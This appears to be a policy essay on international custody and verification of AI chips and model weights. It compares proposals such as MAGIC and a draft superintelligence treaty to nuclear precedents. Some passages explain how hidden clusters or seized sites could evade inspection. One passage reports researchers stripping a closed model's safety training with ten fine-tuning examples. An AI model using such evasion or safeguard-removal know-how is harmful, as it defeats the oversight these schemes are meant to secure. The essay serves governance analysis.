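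### Objections to sharing

Some critics of an "IAEA for AI" have argued that governments do not agree on the danger. Belfield replies that testing models will produce evidence of it. To the objection that software is intangible, he answers that training needs enormous physical plants. This argument is somewhat weaker now that frontier runs need less compute, and it never applied to copied weights. Critics have also argued that the IAEA itself has failed, but Belfield replies that most assessments consider it a success at inspection and at building consensus. This reply concerns the IAEA's work as an inspector, which is a better precedent for AI than its record as a supplier.

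Dennis and colleagues raise the objection that sharing in general may be unnecessary, because anyone can download capable models and prices are falling. They answer that heavy use was still expensive in early 2025, when processing a million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and a million of output with a leading model cost about $18. That was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access, which pooled compute would not fix.

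Sharing could also help people who want to misuse AI, though a provider can reduce this risk by offering models over the internet without releasing the weights. And governments may not pay. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid.

The most relevant objection to Belfield's plan is that it could be coercive. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. The Secure Chips Agreement would work in much the same way. Belfield answers that American export controls exist anyway, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries, including China, a way to regain access. He expected the controls to last because both American parties supported them. In December 2025, however, President Trump said he would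 let Nvidia sell one of its stronger chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with no international agency involved.

### Who would be refused, and who would buy directly

A fuel guarantor turns away the states whose restraint matters most, and an AI agency would face the same problem. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than a universal one. According to Bogaart and colleagues, China has received only about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States. Refusing China more chips would give it further reason to make its own, as the American fuel cut-off gave South Africa a reason to enrich uranium.

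States that exporters trust may not need an agency to obtain chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries. That month the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE agreed to invest in American data centres. In November the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

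Belfield had named the UAE and Saudi Arabia as countries that might resent his agreement. Both obtained chips without it, and the published terms do not appear to stop either from training frontier models. Direct sales let Washington choose the recipients and gave favoured buyers a simpler deal than an agency could offer, as they had with reactor fuel in the 1950s.

Belfield's agreement would limit such deals by forbidding exports to uncertified states, a rule the IAEA's founders never imposed on nuclear trade. The United States would have to let an agency block American sales. Without that rule, a compute pool would mainly attract countries too poor to interest the chip companies and countries that had quarrelled with Washington. The pool could help the poor countries if donors kept paying for new chips, but it could offer little to the others because it would need American approval to buy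 chips for them.

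## International custody of AI chips and model weights

A stricter group of proposals would put advanced AI itself under international control, as the 1946 plan would have done with uranium. Their supporters mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks, and they think nobody yet knows how to make it safe. An international body could control the right to train advanced models, the chips used to train them, or the finished weights.

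### One facility with the sole right to train

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the proposal closest to the 1946 plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The consortium would run the only facility in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual threshold in Belfield's scheme. *Taking control* (2023) added that a worldwide cap on compute would let the facility study dangerous systems without having to race anyone.

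MAGIC would keep its models on computers cut off from the internet. Staff would have to pass strict background checks and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. The consortium would share results it had judged safe with member states, probably starting with scientific and medical discoveries.

Member governments would make cloud companies block large training runs by anyone else. These companies already record their customers' usage, so they could detect a forbidden run on their own machines, but not one in a private or military data centre. Members would therefore also have to track chips and stop exporting them to non-members.

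Hausenloy and colleagues left political feasibility aside. They acknowledged that one laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many. They also saw a danger in the facility's own research. If the facility found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model and the method leaked, others could apply it to the largest models.

The consortium would have been easier to start in 2023 than it is now. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 operations each, so governments would have to shut down or absorb many existing programmes. In 1946, by contrast, only one government had the plants that Baruch proposed to hand over.

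Later campaigns took up Baruch's name. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* called for a federal intergovernmental organisation to manage AI's risks and benefits. Guerreschi, the coalition's president, has since focused on winning over people who might persuade President Trump to seek a treaty, including Vance and the heads of AI companies. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* proposes that an international organisation also fund safe uses of AI, which would give every member a stake in how fast AI advances.

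### Chips in declared sites

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days.

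Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Governments would register every chip in these clusters, by serial number where possible, update the register every 90 days and obtain approval before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

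An Executive Council would run the agreement by consensus. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. A training run between the two thresholds could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing.

Larger hidden sites are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues consider 100,000 H100s hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. To find small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, informers and short-notice inspections. The 16-chip limit is meant to make undetected training slow. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

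Better training methods would undermine this limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If this trend continued, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues think this restriction is enforceable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but enforcing it would require governments to monitor those people's work.

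*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", under which the chips themselves would enforce the limits. Owners would keep their chips, but each chip would stop after a fixed number of operations or need a regulator's licence to continue. A chip registry and audits would support these controls, as in Belfield's scheme. Regulators would lower the threshold whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less computation.

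Both schemes leave chips on the territory of the states that use them, where the government could seize them. A plutonium store beside the owner's reprocessing plant has the same main weakness. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, since a run of 10^26 takes that many chips about a month. Other governments would know about the seizure but would have little time to respond.

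Chips have one advantage over plutonium for a custodian, who might be able to switch them off remotely. Scher and colleagues include this among the possible safeguards. They also expect that gathering chips in known places would make it easier for other states to disable them by other means.

### Which verification tools exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty tools for monitoring and controlling AI hardware. The table shows some of the main ones.

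| Readiness in April 2026 | Tools |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection, cloud companies' usage records, rough detection of large sites from their power use, export controls |
| Needs engineering work | Registers of individual chips, locating a chip from the delay in its replies |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches inside chips |
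| Speculative | Large runs that start only with several governments' cryptographic approval, built-in limits on the links between chips |

The tools a treaty would need most are among the least developed. Inspectors can find a data centre and count its chips, but they cannot tell from its power use whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's records with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Nvidia designed the H100's operation counters for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them.

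Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues think engineers could add controls to existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips. Until then, their draft would depend on inspectors at the sites, and chips they could not check adequately would have to stay switched off.

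Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model needed much faster links than running a finished one, so slow cables would prevent training but still let the chips run finished models. This may stop working, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, but the technique is improving quickly.

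Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. IAEA seals work on the same principle. This is a sensible standard for detecting tampering, but the evidence would not stop a government that had openly seized a site and needed the chips for only a few weeks.

### Why a deposited file does not bind its owner

Unlike a state that deposits plutonium, a developer that deposits a model's weights can keep an identical copy. Theft of weights is also harder to notice, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

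| Deposited item | What the owner can still do | How inspectors can tell that some is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Nothing until the store releases it | They weigh and measure the stock |
| Chips | Use them remotely for permitted work | They count the chips and check serial numbers |
| Weights | Anything, if the owner kept a copy | They cannot tell from the deposited file |

Model weights can also be copied quickly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection of 25 gigabits a second, the speed Scher and colleagues use to distinguish separate machines from a linked cluster, could transfer it in just over five minutes.

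Their draft treaty includes a limited form of deposit. On request, a state would give the technical staff saved versions of the model from an approved training run, including the finished one. Inspectors could then test the model for dangerous abilities, but the developer would keep its own copy.

Custody of weights would restrain the owner only if all of the following were true:

1. No copy exists outside the store. A developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, so other states could believe this only if the training took place inside the store.
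2. Nobody can take a copy out, whether by hacking, by bribing staff or by using the model's answers to train an imitation.
3. Nobody elsewhere can train an equivalent model.
4. Anyone who does obtain a copy lacks the chips to run it, or has chips that refuse to.

A facility like MAGIC could meet the first condition for models it trained itself, but not for models companies already have. Preventing equivalent models and stopping stolen copies from running would both require control over chips outside the store. Custody of weights could therefore work only alongside custody of chips. Chips are more like plutonium than weights are, because governments can count them and each chip can be in only one place.

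Developers elsewhere now produce similar models within months and publish the weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. By Epoch AI's measure of general ability, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a wider gap of six to seven months in finding and exploiting software flaws.

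If an agency had taken six months to decide whether to release a leading model, anyone could have downloaded another model with similar general test scores by then. Custody of a single company's weights would give software companies a few months to repair flaws before attackers had the same tools. A longer delay would require the consent of every developer close to the frontier, including the Chinese companies that publish their weights.

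An agency might instead hold a decryption key. The developer would encrypt the weights, and sealed chips would decrypt them only with the agency's permission. A stolen encrypted file would then be useless, but the developer could still have kept an unencrypted copy. According to Ansari, the sealed mode on leading AI chips also did not yet work across several chips, so it could not run the largest models, which need several.

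Depositing model weights can even increase the danger, because the original copy stays where it was and thieves gain a second place to steal from. Moving plutonium into a store, by contrast, removes it from a less secure place.

However, the ease of copying model weights would help an agency guarantee access to a model. The IAEA's LEU reserve would be empty after three reactor reloads, whereas one deposited model could serve any number of states that had lost their usual provider, provided the agency had enough chips to run it. But the model would soon fall behind newer ones, and its developer would have to trust the agency with an extremely valuable trade secret.

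### The case against restricting weights

Many people outside the richest countries depend on model weights they can download. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting these weights would harm both access and safety. He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. Organisations elsewhere can run a small downloaded model on an ordinary server and adapt it to their own language and laws. Without such a model, they would have to send their data to a foreign company.

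*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which advocates open software, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who use a model on a phone to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal. According to the report, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

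On safety, Gomes expects restrictions to push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. His clearest evidence is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case involved evading chip controls, so it is a stronger warning about chip custody than about limits on model weights.

Researchers removed the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, through the company's own service for customising models. Keeping weights secret therefore does not prevent this kind of misuse, but it does let the company correct the fault or close the customer's account. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

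Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using released models. Their draft would limit further training of these models to 10^23 operations, to prevent large improvements. This limit would not preserve safeguards that a user can remove by training the model on ten examples.

The draft would still allow much of what Mozilla describes. States could train small models without approval and keep running existing ones, and the technical staff could exempt safe applications such as medical technology. It would restrict general-purpose models more. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the proposed maximum. The access argument is therefore strong against a general ban on open weights but weaker against a limit on future training, which would also apply to companies with closed models.

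Gomes wants governments to allow open weights and check their use through the chips. That would preserve access, but it relies on secure hardware that Ansari found is years away, and people can already run smaller models on home computers without that hardware.

### What 1946 and 1982 suggest about consent

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an international AI monopoly would meet some of the same obstacles as international control of atomic energy. The main obstacle in 1946 was the unequal position of the United States and the Soviet Union. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports the argument that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On this view, the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other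 and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb.

The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by giving China the same veto as the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. In 2025 they estimated that lead at around six months, compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs, so there is less to give up. Both countries would gather their chips in the same 120 days, which avoids the dispute over who should disarm first. Each would still suspect the other of hiding chips, much as neither could verify the other's stock of bomb material by 1953.

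The plutonium talks failed largely because owners would not let an agency withhold their material. The draft treaty would create a stronger right of refusal, under which a Chinese inspector could block an American company's training run and an American inspector could block a Chinese one. In return, both countries could keep using existing AI, and each would have some assurance that the other was not building superintelligence. Only governments that consider superintelligence a serious danger would value that assurance, and Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither country's government was worried enough to stop.

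Other states would have less say than they had in 1956, when Bhabha objected to control by 23 governors in Vienna. Two governments would set the rules, and a state that stayed outside could not expect to buy AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most of them, is a particular difficulty because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

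Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, but they warn that American talk of a race could start one. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail. Joint research would let each country keep its own chips and models, so neither would have to accept the loss of control that governments refused in 1946 and 1982.
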